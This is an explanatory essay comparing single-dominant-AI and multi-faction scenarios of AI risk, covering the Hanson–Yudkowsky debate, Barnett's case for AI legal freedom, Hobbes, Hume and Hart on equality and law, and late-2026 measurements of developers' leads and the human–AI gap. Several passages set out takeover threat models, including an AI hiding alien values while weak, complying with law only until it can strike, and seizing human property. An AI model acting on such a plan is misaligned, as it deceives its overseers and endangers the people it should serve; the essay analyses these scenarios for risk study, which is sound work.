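# One dominant AI or many factions: how a large capability gap changes the analysis of AI risk

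## Two scenarios and the terms needed to compare them

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about who will hold power once AI systems surpass people at most intellectual work. Some expect an intelligence-gap scenario, in which one AI, or a group of AIs acting together, gets so far ahead of humanity that human resistance would hardly affect the outcome. Others expect a multi-faction scenario, in which many agents, human and artificial, each have enough power that the others must take them into account. The difference matters because most of what economists, lawyers and political scientists know about conflict comes from dealings among humans, whose abilities differ very little compared with the gap in the first scenario. Some of that knowledge may not apply when the gap is that large.

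An AI that wants something humans own could buy it, sue for it or take it. Writers on both sides have used sunlight as an example. A very advanced AI might want to surround the Sun with energy collectors, and people on Earth would then need it to leave a gap for their sunlight. The economist Robin Hanson touched on this in a 2008 blog exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson expected future powers to enforce limited property rights, "such as to land or sunlight", to keep the peace among themselves. Even people who no longer produced anything would then receive a tiny share of a vast income, and could live on it comfortably.

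Yudkowsky later calculated that Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that left the hole for sunlight to reach Earth would give up less than half a billionth of the energy it could collect. He compared this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, a request Yudkowsky said Arnault would refuse.

Both writers think the AI would give up almost nothing by sparing humanity. They disagree about whether anyone would make it do so. In Hanson's future, other powerful agents would, because they want property rules to hold, and an agent that breaks those rules makes trouble for itself. In Yudkowsky's, nobody is both able and willing to hold the AI to account on humanity's behalf, and even a small loss gives the AI a reason not to spare humanity.

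Lawsuits also belong to the multi-faction scenario, because they presuppose a court that can enforce its judgments against the AI as well as against humans. In the *Virginia Law Review*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, which are suits for damages. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals that benefit both, and peace would become the better strategy for each side. An AI that wanted land would offer to buy it, and would sue if the seller broke the contract. An AI that could ignore every ruling might still use the courts when convenient, but the law would no longer constrain it.

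### Capability, factions and singletons

Capability means how much an agent can get done across all the tasks relevant to its goals. In their 2008 exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky measured it differently. Yudkowsky defined a mind's power as its ability to find the few possibilities that serve its goals among a great many that don't. For example, almost all arrangements of a car's parts are useless for travel, and an engineer finds one of the few that work. Hanson preferred to measure total capacity to do things, which is close to economic output. A brilliant mind with no money, machines or allies scores high by Yudkowsky's measure and low by Hanson's. Much of the dispute about AI concerns how fast such a mind could turn its intelligence into the kind of capacity Hanson measured.

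The comparison also depends on which humans the AI is measured against. An AI that beats every individual chip designer may still be weaker than the chip industry. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl even calls corporations, democracies and religions superintelligences already, since they can do things that no person can do alone. Hanson had made a similar point: humanity is roughly ten orders of magnitude larger than one human, so an agent able to take over the world has to be larger than one human by about that much. This estimate is crude, because organised people with good tools achieve more than the same number of isolated people, and badly organised people achieve less, but humanity as a whole is the right comparison.

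A faction is a group that acts together and whose support or opposition can change what others are able to do. Size alone does not make a group a faction. Humanity currently consists of many factions, including states, companies and armies, and some of them might side with an AI against others.

Counting AIs is harder than counting people, because operators can run thousands of copies of one system. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat any amount of powerful machinery as one AI so long as it "does not seriously compete with itself as it grows" (*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). By this definition, a million copies that work toward the same end are one AI, while two systems from the same laboratory are separate AIs if their goals conflict.

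The term singleton comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton need not involve an AI. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. It may also contain an enormous number of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, which is a much weaker prediction than that one machine will conquer everyone else.

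A decisive strategic advantage is a position from which conquest would succeed. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018) takes the term from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as a level of advantage "sufficient to enable complete world domination". Takahashi instead requires that the agent have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents, which is stricter and easier to apply. An agent could hold such an advantage and never use it, and a singleton could form by treaty without anyone having held it. The advantage is unilateral if one AI holds it without help, and it is a coordination advantage if several AIs hold it only jointly, provided they are able to act together.

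### The human–AI gap and the lead

People who say that AI will be "far ahead" may mean ahead of humanity or ahead of other AIs. The human–AI gap is the difference in capability between the strongest AI and humanity as a whole. The lead is the difference in capability between the strongest AI and the next strongest AI.

Writers usually give a developer's lead in months, which can be misleading because the same lead produces a larger capability gap when progress is faster. If AI capability doubles every year, a developer six months ahead has a system about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the developer's system is 64 times as capable.

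The two quantities can vary separately, which gives four combinations.

| Human–AI gap | Lead | The resulting world | How an AI gets what humans own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Many AIs and many human groups, each able to help or hurt the others | It buys or sues |
| Small | Large | One AI well ahead of other AIs, but human institutions can still restrain it | It buys or sues, at least for now |
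| Large | Small | Many AIs of similar strength, with humans far behind them all | It depends on whether other AIs protect human owners |
| Large | Large | One AI ahead of everybody | It takes what it wants |

Most confusion comes from the case where the human–AI gap is large but the lead is small. This sounds like the multi-faction scenario because there are many AIs, but that does not by itself make humans one faction among equals. Humans would have little to offer the AIs or threaten them with, so the outcome may be closer to the intelligence-gap scenario, especially if the AIs act together.

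In 2008, Yudkowsky granted for the sake of argument Hanson's picture of a large AI economy in which AIs trade improvements with one another. He wrote that humans were still "not out of the woods", because AIs could adopt each other's discoveries and biological brains could not. Humanity would be like a country in which no one can invest and which new technology never reaches. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that an AI that took human property might not look like a thief to other AIs, just as a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn does not look like one to his neighbours.

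The example shows that the strong can keep strict property rules among themselves while having none that protect the weak, but not that AIs would treat humans this way. Unlike hens, human owners might hold shares in the same companies as AIs or rely on the same courts, so excluding them might harm the AIs too.

### The debate since 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about the lead. They disagreed about whether AI progress would be local and sudden, inside one project, or would spread across an economy. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself and plans to suddenly "take over the world". The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed to build computer tools that would help a team build still better ones, and in 1968 he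 demonstrated hypertext, video conferencing and email to an audience of a thousand. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without displacing anyone. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as the few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought the precedent failed because Engelbart's tools did not change the human brain, which did the inventing. An AI that could redesign itself would feed each improvement into the process that produced the next, so he expected growth to be either flat or explosive. The gains would also stay with the AI that made them, because AIs built on different designs would struggle to exchange ideas or code. His argument would apply equally whether the explosion took a week or two years. He had already described the intelligence-gap scenario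 in June 2008, when he wrote that such an AI would not be bound to cooperate with "large societies of equal-level entities".

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had direct evidence. Hanson relied on one failed project and the general record of economic growth, and Yudkowsky conceded that his own account of past growth was "mere analogic reasoning". Hanson's best objection was that a model of two things that speed each other up will always predict an explosion if it leaves out everything that slows them down. Yudkowsky's best reply was that growth figures from a world of unchanging human brains cannot show what happens when the researchers themselves get faster. Both points still stand. They did agree on how to divide up the outcomes. By December, Hanson was writing that the future would, to a first approximation, be either a singleton or competitive.

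Bostrom's 2014 book made the same distinction between singleton and multipolar outcomes. On Takahashi's reading, an AI in a multipolar world could in principle gain a decisive strategic advantage, but treaties or interactions among the agents prevent it. Such a world can still become a singleton later. Takahashi therefore separates it from an "ecosystem" of interdependent AIs that reach a technical limit before any of them can dominate. Separating the two is useful because a balance that depends on politics must be constantly maintained.

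In January 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge restated the choice as one between "AI monotheism", in which one AI ends up controlling everything, and "AI polytheism", in which many AIs of roughly equal power coexist for a long time. Polytheism ranges from an oligopoly of a few AIs, which game theory can describe, to a "fully diluted" population so large that economics and evolutionary theory describe it better. Millidge also pointed out that economists who predict shareholders will prosper after human-level AI are assuming many independent agents and a working law of property. Under a singleton, owning capital would mean nothing, because owners would keep it only as long as the singleton allowed.

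The terms "singleton" and "multipolar", like "monotheism" and "polytheism", describe how power is distributed among AIs. They don't specify how powerful humans are relative to those AIs. Humans may be full participants in a polytheistic world or only bystanders, so the argument that humans will be safe because there will be many AIs leaves out the capability gap between humans and AIs.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' public statements into three doctrines and notes that many people hedge between them. Holders of the dominance doctrine expect the first developer of superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage and keep control of its system. The paper's main sources for this doctrine include Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and, on how a state might gain a strategic monopoly, *Superintelligence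 Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Holders of the extinction doctrine expect AI to advance at the same pace but think no one will keep control of it. Holders of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing economic and political order. People would keep a place in that order, at least as consumers and owners of capital.

In the terms used here, the dominance doctrine is mainly a claim about the lead, and the extinction doctrine is a claim about the human–AI gap. Yudkowsky and Soares can now say that whether one AI or many will emerge is a "hard call" and remain as pessimistic as before, because their argument depends on humans being weaker than the AIs, not on how many AIs there are.

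On the multi-faction side, Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, wants AIs to pursue their goals openly within a legal framework, as part of a wider model that treats AIs as parties under common law. Salib and Goldstein make a similar case for AI rights. Millidge leans toward predicting many AIs, on what he calls weak circumstantial evidence, but he finds this little reassurance because competition may push AIs away from human values even if they start out sharing them. He also noticed that belief in a single dominant AI was strongest when OpenAI was years ahead of everyone else, and that belief in many AIs has grown now that several laboratories are close together. As he says, the single-AI view predicts this kind of race. The number of competitors today is therefore poor evidence about how many will be left at the end, though a close finish would make it harder for any one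 of them to shut out the rest.

### What a large gap would have to bring with it

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over the world very easily and by many different routes. Without that assumption, an AI deciding whether to attempt a takeover faces a much more complicated choice.

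The assumption combines several steps. Faction-style reasoning treats each party as one that the others must take into account, and it would fail only if all the steps below held. An AI being much more intelligent than people is not enough. The steps are not independent, and a wide enough gap would make several of them easier at once, but if any one failed, humans would keep some protection or some bargaining power.

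1. The strongest AIs outgrow humanity as a whole, with its governments, armies and companies, and not only its individual experts.
2. Either one AI pulls far enough ahead to shut out its rivals, or several AIs manage to act together.
3. Greater intelligence turns into power over resources and over other agents, and does so before opponents can respond.
4. Seizing what humans have brings an AI more than going on trading with them, after it has allowed for the cost and risk of a fight.
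5. If several AIs remain, none of them needs human support against the others, and the rules they keep among themselves leave humans out.
6. Laws and bargains that humans made while they were strong stop binding the AIs once the balance has shifted.

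## Why law and balance of power restrain agents of comparable strength

Matthew Barnett, who wants AIs to have legal freedom, set out the takeover story in four steps to show which ones he rejects. First, an AI, or a group of AIs acting as one agent, appears with values so unlike human values that its ideal world would be terrible for people. Second, while it is weak, it lies about those values because people would shut it down if they knew them. Third, once it is strong enough, it strikes suddenly and takes over the world. Fourth, with nothing left to constrain it, it remakes the universe to suit itself.

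In Barnett's rival model, AIs still have alien values and still lie, but the strike and everything after it never happen. Instead, AIs "compromise, trade, and act within a system of laws" indefinitely, much as humans do now. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, gets rich and buys them. The laws would develop from today's institutions, so humans would probably keep substantial legal rights and the income from their property and investments, even once they were weak compared with the AIs.

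Barnett expects ordinary humans to become economically obsolete, while AIs and people who have upgraded their own minds end up with most of the wealth and influence. He compares humanity's position to retirement. Pensioners can't earn much by working, but they live on savings and on payments that earlier lawmakers arranged, and nobody proposes to rob them just because they are no longer useful. This arrangement would continue even if AIs didn't care about human welfare, as long as they wanted stable, predictable law, because the laws they upheld would include the ones that pay humans.

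Barnett grants that AIs may be hostile and dishonest, but he argues that other agents would restrain them. He makes an exception for an AI stronger than everyone else combined, including other AIs, so his model doesn't cover the intelligence-gap scenario. He thinks that scenario is unlikely to arrive while humans still run the world, and he put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within fifty years at perhaps 10 per cent.

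### Hanson's case for law over shared values

Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) reaches a similar position by asking what people should want from powerful neighbours. When Hanson asked his law and economics students what kind of future robots they would choose, most wanted robots that were short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Two dozen experts at a workshop around the same time mostly accepted highly capable robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed what matters most. Someone who had to leave their country, he argued, would want to know whether people in the new one valued their skills, whether goods were cheap, and whether thieves would leave them alone. They would not look for a country full of sickly people, or choose one by how its inhabitants answered the World Values Survey, an international poll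 on beliefs.

Once robots are vastly more capable than people, Hanson instead compares our situation to choosing a country to retire in, where it matters most that the locals respect property. As in his debate with Yudkowsky, he expected humans to live comfortably on what they owned, but only if the robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves.

That condition may be hard to meet, and Hanson said more about how to meet it in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that a powerful AI with the wrong values would mean disaster. Hanson argued that our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people who looked and talked like them, whereas trade, contracts and treaties now keep it between people with very little in common. These arrangements require ways to make commitments and monitor the acts that matter.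 The parties must be able to translate each other's languages and know what behaviour to expect, but they can want quite different things. Hanson recommended that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many natural alliances would include both, and that peacekeeping institutions make as few formal distinctions between them as possible.

Law of this kind would not stop richer AIs from outbidding humans. Hanson compared this to cars displacing horses, after which most horses' work was not worth the cost of keeping them. He suggested that people save a little now and rely on high returns and secure property rights to support their descendants.

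*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that an AI that wanted what humans wanted would in principle be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. Hanson could accept this and still recommend law, as protection for people who may fail to get the values right. A reader commenting on *Prefer Law to Values* raised an objection that is harder to answer. If engineers can build robots that value obeying the law, the reader saw no reason not to give them other values as well. The robots' values would then be restraining them, and Hanson's advice to worry less about values holds up only if robots obey because they would lose more than they gained by disobeying. Another reader added that fair markets appeared only once something stopped the elite from cheating, so the law would need an effective way to prevent anyone from centralising power.

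### What keeps a strong agent within the law

Suppose an AI in the multi-faction scenario wants a harbour that belongs to a human town, and is strong enough to drive the townspeople out. Other agents might punish it by seizing its assets, cutting it off from trade or attacking it. The AI also benefits from secure property rights, since people and AIs build and sell more when they expect to keep the proceeds. Taking the harbour by force would weaken that expectation, because other owners would worry about losing their own property.

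Let G be what the AI would gain by taking the harbour instead of buying it, L what it would lose if punished, and q the chance of punishment. If the AI is risk-neutral, taking the harbour is worthwhile only if G is greater than q × L. If the penalty is a hundred times the gain, a 2 per cent chance of punishment is enough to deter theft. So law can survive considerable inequality, because the punishers need not be sure of winning. It fails when the AI is confident that nobody can punish it, because q is then so small that even a large penalty hardly matters.

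For these incentives to protect the town, several conditions have to hold.

1. Others can find out what the AI did. An AI that got the harbour through a fraud too subtle for anyone to trace would have nothing to fear.
2. The agents who would punish the AI are together stronger than it and whoever sides with it, and they stay stronger after it has struck the first blow.
3. They are willing to pay the cost of punishing it, even though the victims are human.
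4. The AI wants things that others will produce only if their property is safe, and it can't make those things as cheaply itself.
5. The AI has possessions that others could take, so it needs the protection of the rules too.
6. Other owners don't see human property as a separate category, so an attack on it looks to them like a threat to their own.

If humans fall far behind but several AIs remain comparable in strength, the other AIs could punish one that harmed a human town, but it is doubtful that they would bother. If one AI gets far ahead of the others, they could not punish it even if they were willing.

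Barnett argues that fear of precedent makes the strong willing to respect the rights of the weak. His example is that well-run societies do not confiscate the wealth of everyone over 80, even though people over 80 could hardly fight back, because younger people would worry that they might be next. Newer models make older AIs obsolete, so an AI might similarly see humans as the first in a line of superseded generations that it will one day join. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because AIs do not expect to become human the way a 40-year-old expects to turn 80. Ageing AIs could therefore demand a rule that protects obsolete AIs but not humans.

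These incentives produce obedience only while they last. Critics of Barnett expect a hostile AI to comply with the law, build up trust and resources, and wait until it could break the law without consequences. Barnett's model allows for an AI with this plan, but he doubts that the opportunity would ever come, or that violence would then be the better way for the AI to get what it wants.

### Hobbes, Hume and Hart on equality

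Philosophers have long connected law with rough equality of strength. In the seventeenth century, Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that the weakest person can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others" in the same danger. He thought minds were even more equal than bodies, because prudence comes from experience, which everyone gains equally in equal time. At first this equality causes war, because two people who want the same thing both hope to get it, and each has reason to attack before the other does. The misery of war gives them a reason to set up a common power over them all. Only that power makes promises reliable, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words".

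Humans could still plot against an AI that depended on data centres and power lines within their reach, provided it didn't notice. A much more capable AI would be harder to surprise, and it would gain experience faster than humans do, since thousands of copies could pool what each had learned. Hobbes held that no fixed number of allies makes a confederacy safe. It has enough when its enemy doesn't see the odds as plainly favouring an attack. He also held that allies who don't act under one direction are easily subdued by a few opponents who agree among themselves, and humanity's more than eight billion people have nothing like a single direction.

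Hobbes discusses irresistible power in a later chapter, *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, which explains God's right to rule. He argues that people agree to have a sovereign because none of them can master all the rest by force. If one man had possessed irresistible power, he would have had no reason not to rule and defend everyone "according to his own discretion". Such a ruler needs nobody's agreement. He may protect his subjects but does not owe them protection, and in Hobbes's view he even has a right to make them suffer.

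In *Of Justice* (1751), David Hume held that rules of justice exist only because they are useful. People would not invent property in a world of unlimited plenty, and they stop respecting it in a shipwreck. He then imagined rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought humans ought to treat them gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice, and the creatures could own nothing by right: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." *Hume on Resentment* observes that these creatures can obey, give up their goods and resent their position. Although they are rational, they have no rights because they are not parties to the conventions that create rights.

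Hume thought the rules of justice spread from families to societies, and then between societies, as each group found it useful to deal with the next. The rules extend only as far as those dealings are useful, so AIs might keep property rules among themselves that leave out humans, just as farmers' property rules leave out hens.

Once one side is far stronger, Hume leaves the weaker side with only the other's compassion, and his own examples show how little protection that can give. He wrote that Europeans imagined themselves this far above the indigenous peoples they colonised, and threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". They only had to believe in the gap to act this way. Barnett responds to comparisons with colonialism by arguing that conquerors and conquered were separate societies with separate laws and little shared history, while AIs will inherit much of their law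 from humans.

Another of Hume's examples gives Barnett some support. Men acting together were strong enough to deny women all property, and in many nations they did, but Hume thought women could commonly use their charm to break up the men's alliance and share in the rights of society. Women also lived in the same households as men, and Hanson recommends this kind of intermingling for humans and robots.

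Hume's creatures are also an extreme case, because they cannot resist at all. People who could still sabotage a power station or shut down a chip factory would be in a better position, though Hume did not say how much ability to resist is needed to have property rights.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart developed the link between equality and law more fully in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He listed five ordinary facts that give any society a reason to have rules about violence, property and promises: people are vulnerable to attack, roughly equal in strength, only somewhat altruistic, short of resources, and limited in understanding and willpower. Hart stressed that these facts could have been different. If humans had shells that protected them from one another, an obvious reason to forbid killing would disappear. An AI with backup copies on several continents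 would have similar protection.

Hart's "approximate equality" means that no individual is strong enough to dominate the others for long without help, since even the strongest person has to sleep. Joseph Raz (1993), in *H. L. A. Hart (1907-1992)*, a survey of Hart's work, described this as a need for cooperation from at least some of the others. Human dictators need soldiers and clerks, who sometimes refuse. An AI could staff its own army and offices with thousands of copies of itself, none of which would sleep, so it might escape Hart's limit without being cleverer than a human dictator.

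Hart thought sanctions work because the people willing to uphold the rules are normally stronger than any likely combination of people who would break them. He added that law is impossible among agents prepared to destroy others no matter what happens to them, since no penalty deters them. If some individuals were vastly stronger than the rest, trying to punish them would be at least as dangerous as what they did. The weak would then submit to a strong man on the best terms they could get, in return for his "protection". Because resources are scarce, there would be several strong men in an uneasy peace, with rules for matters none of them wanted to fight over. Hart's real-world example was the international order, where for centuries law did not cover matters that states considered vital.

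If AIs were far more capable than humans but the leading AI were only slightly ahead of the others, the world might look much like this. How humans would fare is hard to predict. Their property would be worth little to the AIs, like the small fraction of sunlight that reaches Earth, so it might be one of the matters the AIs settle by rule. But for the same reason, no AI would go to war to defend it.

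Hart also denied that law must protect everyone. A society must protect enough people to keep the system running, and it can use the resulting power to subjugate the rest. In slave-owning societies, people who were morally sensitive to one another's claims could treat the killing of a slave as merely an offence against the owner. They took slaves' labour and freedom for generations without concluding that their own property was at risk. This weakens the argument from precedent, which works only where the strong do not firmly distinguish themselves from the victims.

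Hart warned that organised courts and police increase the risk of oppression, because a central power can use them against people whose support it does not need. Courts and armies currently depend on human labour, which gives humans some leverage over them. Humans would lose that leverage if AIs came to do the work.

### Wealth, nations, firms or species

Barnett's other argument is statistical. To judge how likely one agent is to end up with nearly all the power, he looks at the distribution of wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among businesses. These usually follow something like a Pareto distribution, in which a few holders have a great deal and most have little, but a single holder rarely has more than about 80 per cent. Before considering anything specific to AI, Barnett therefore thinks it unlikely that one AI could easily take over the world.

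Nations are better evidence than wealth or revenue that power stays divided. Laws against theft and monopoly help keep wealth and revenue from concentrating, so using those figures to show that law will hold is partly circular. No higher authority enforces such laws on nations, yet no nation has ever had 80 per cent of the world's power. Regional history is less reassuring, since Rome once ruled every shore of the Mediterranean.

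The largest holder's share is a poor guide to how the weakest fare. In a Pareto distribution that fits the 80–20 rule, the top fifth hold 80 per cent of the total, the top 1 per cent hold about 53 per cent, and the bottom half hold about 9 per cent. If AIs filled the top of such a distribution and humans filled the bottom, humans would have very little even though no single AI was dominant.

Some critics think Barnett should have looked at how power is divided between species. Humans control most of the land that other large animals would need, and decide which of them survive. Power among humans is as dispersed as Barnett says, with nobody holding close to 80 per cent of it, but this has not helped gorillas.

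Species are also a poor sample, because only one species has become this dominant, and the others did not design it, train it or bring it up inside their own institutions. Which comparison is better depends on the size of the human–AI gap. Nations and companies all consist of people, so their differences in power arise among agents with much the same brains, while species differ in the brains themselves. Nations and companies are therefore the better comparison for someone who expects AIs to be slightly better than people, and species are better for someone who expects a difference like that between chimpanzees and humans. Neither comparison can show how large the gap will be, so what a person concludes from the statistics depends mostly on what they already believed about it. Barnett also accepts revolutions as a reasonable comparison, which is one reason he calls takeover unlikely rather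 than impossible.

### Coexistence among unequal species

Biology also supplies an optimistic argument, which is that stronger species often don't exterminate weaker ones. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander near their young. The wolves could easily catch the young but leave them alone, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. Humans could wipe out bees but protect them because crops need pollination. Swimmers avoid jellyfish because that is easier than killing them all, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton.

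Humans and other animals exterminate few of the species they deal with, and supporters of this argument see no reason why humans and AIs should be an exception. Greater capability would make it easier for an AI to destroy humans, but also to avoid them or work with them, so supporters expect the proportions of these outcomes to stay about the same. Cooperation might even get easier, since an AI could talk to humans. If people could talk to ants, they might well hire them to work in dangerously narrow spaces.

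The argument counts the species that humans leave alone, but this is doubtful evidence about AI because most of those species have nothing that humans want. The relevant cases are those in which the stronger species wanted the land or the food, and they include many rainforest plants and animals that people harmed without ill will. Supporters of the argument concede that an indifferent AI could likewise ruin humanity as a side effect. Greater capability also makes every option easier, but not necessarily to the same degree. Guns and poison made it much easier to kill wolves but hardly helped people live beside them.

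Even where the argument succeeds, it supports only survival without rights. Bees do well under human care, but the beekeeper takes the honey and no court will hear a claim on the bees' behalf. They are safe while they are useful or in nobody's way, which is at best what Hume called "gentle usage". By contrast, in Barnett's model humans would keep their property even when someone stronger wanted it, because other powerful agents would defend their title to it.

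## How large the gaps were in late 2026

The comparisons with nations and with species both depend on how large the gaps are, and nobody can measure either gap directly. The best evidence about the lead is how different developers' models score on the same tests, and the best evidence about the human–AI gap comes from tasks that both models and people have tried. Those tasks are only a small part of what humanity does.

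### How far ahead the leading developer was

In June 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other for about two years. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, allows a finer comparison. It combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score.

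In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put at 174 in a later issue.

The top score rose from 150, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, to 174 fifteen months later, or about 1.6 points a month. At that rate, Google was roughly two months behind in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 was roughly three months ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

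However, the conversion from points to months is not reliable. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average eight points and four months behind the best closed ones. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also eight points apart, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

Differences of two or three points may not mean much. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but by late October Epoch had revised it to 169, a change as large as the gap between OpenAI and Google. In Lee's breakdown by subject, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score ever in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, against 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If AI is to help build the next AI, a lead in software engineering may matter more than an overall lead.

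The top position has also been easy to lose. GPT-4 held it for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder reported that the lead then changed hands 17 times and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Some of this turnover reflects release schedules, since a company can drop to second place just by holding back its next model.

Some lags are longer. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Access to chips is a likely reason. Bogaart and colleagues put the American share of the computing power installed worldwide since 2022 at 72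 per cent, and the Chinese share at about 10 per cent.

These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Public rankings are therefore a poor guide to the real lead. The index would look the same whether Anthropic's best internal model were level with OpenAI's or half a year ahead of it. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would make the rankings even less informative. Cotra's proposal to require companies to sell any model they use internally would help outsiders measure the real lead.

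Cotra mainly worries that AI-driven research will magnify such leads. At 1.6 points a month on the index, a three-month lead is about 5 points. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would be 48 points, the distance between the original GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

### Where models beat people, and where people beat models

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and scores higher for using fewer moves relative to human players. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By October GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 per cent, according to OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*.

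Models went from almost complete failure to roughly human performance within about seven months. The test cannot measure how far a model surpasses people, because scores stop at 100 per cent.

Scores on other tests are also nearing the maximum. OpenAI reported that the same model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Unsolved problems are more informative at this level because they have no answer key and no maximum score.

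The best-known result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills reported that an Anthropic mathematician presented the proof using an unreleased version of Claude, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped with hundreds of other proofs. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra also helped solve long-standing open problems.

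Most tests compare a model with individual people, but every mathematician who tried these problems had failed to solve them. In parts of mathematics, then, AI has done something that humanity had failed to do without it. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though, because a proof is either valid or not, and a model can check many attempts with little computation. Few problems in business or politics have solutions that are so easy to check.

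Epoch tested models on its own staff's work, which is less tidy. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning studies. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help. Mantell and Stewart reported that no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The closed models did best at coding and data analysis, and worst at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None of them met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

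Eleven tasks at one organisation are a small sample, and Epoch's staff were judging work that they do themselves. But the result fits how models performed in a very different setting, the strategy game Slay the Spire. At the basic difficulty, models went from rarely winning to winning over 90 per cent of runs in only six months. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20 per cent, while Mantell and Stewart put top human players at about 85 per cent. The game is nearly a decade old and models' training data included a lot about it, so Epoch also tested its 2026 sequel. At the hardest difficulty there, GPT-6 Astra won 35 per cent of runs, compared with about 95 per cent for top players.

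People may owe some of this advantage to how they learn. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on a test in which models struggled to get better at a complex board game by practising it. Newer models may do better, but an AI that could not learn on the job would have difficulty running a company or a war.

Mills's sources did not think even the internal models far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. The human–AI gap in late 2026 was very uneven, with AI ahead of all of humanity on some mathematical problems but behind an ordinary research employee on open-ended work.

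### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Both gaps could change quickly if AI improves AI and the improved AI speeds up the next improvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The leading companies gave different accounts of how far this process had gone.

Anthropic said Claude was already doing most of the coding, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

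Coding is only part of research, so this implies less acceleration than it seems to. Suppose coding had taken a quarter of researchers' time, and Claude now did all of it instantly while people did the rest at their old speed. Research would then go about 1.33 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.25)). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with other parts of the work, or smaller, because researchers often have to wait for computing time.

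Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved.

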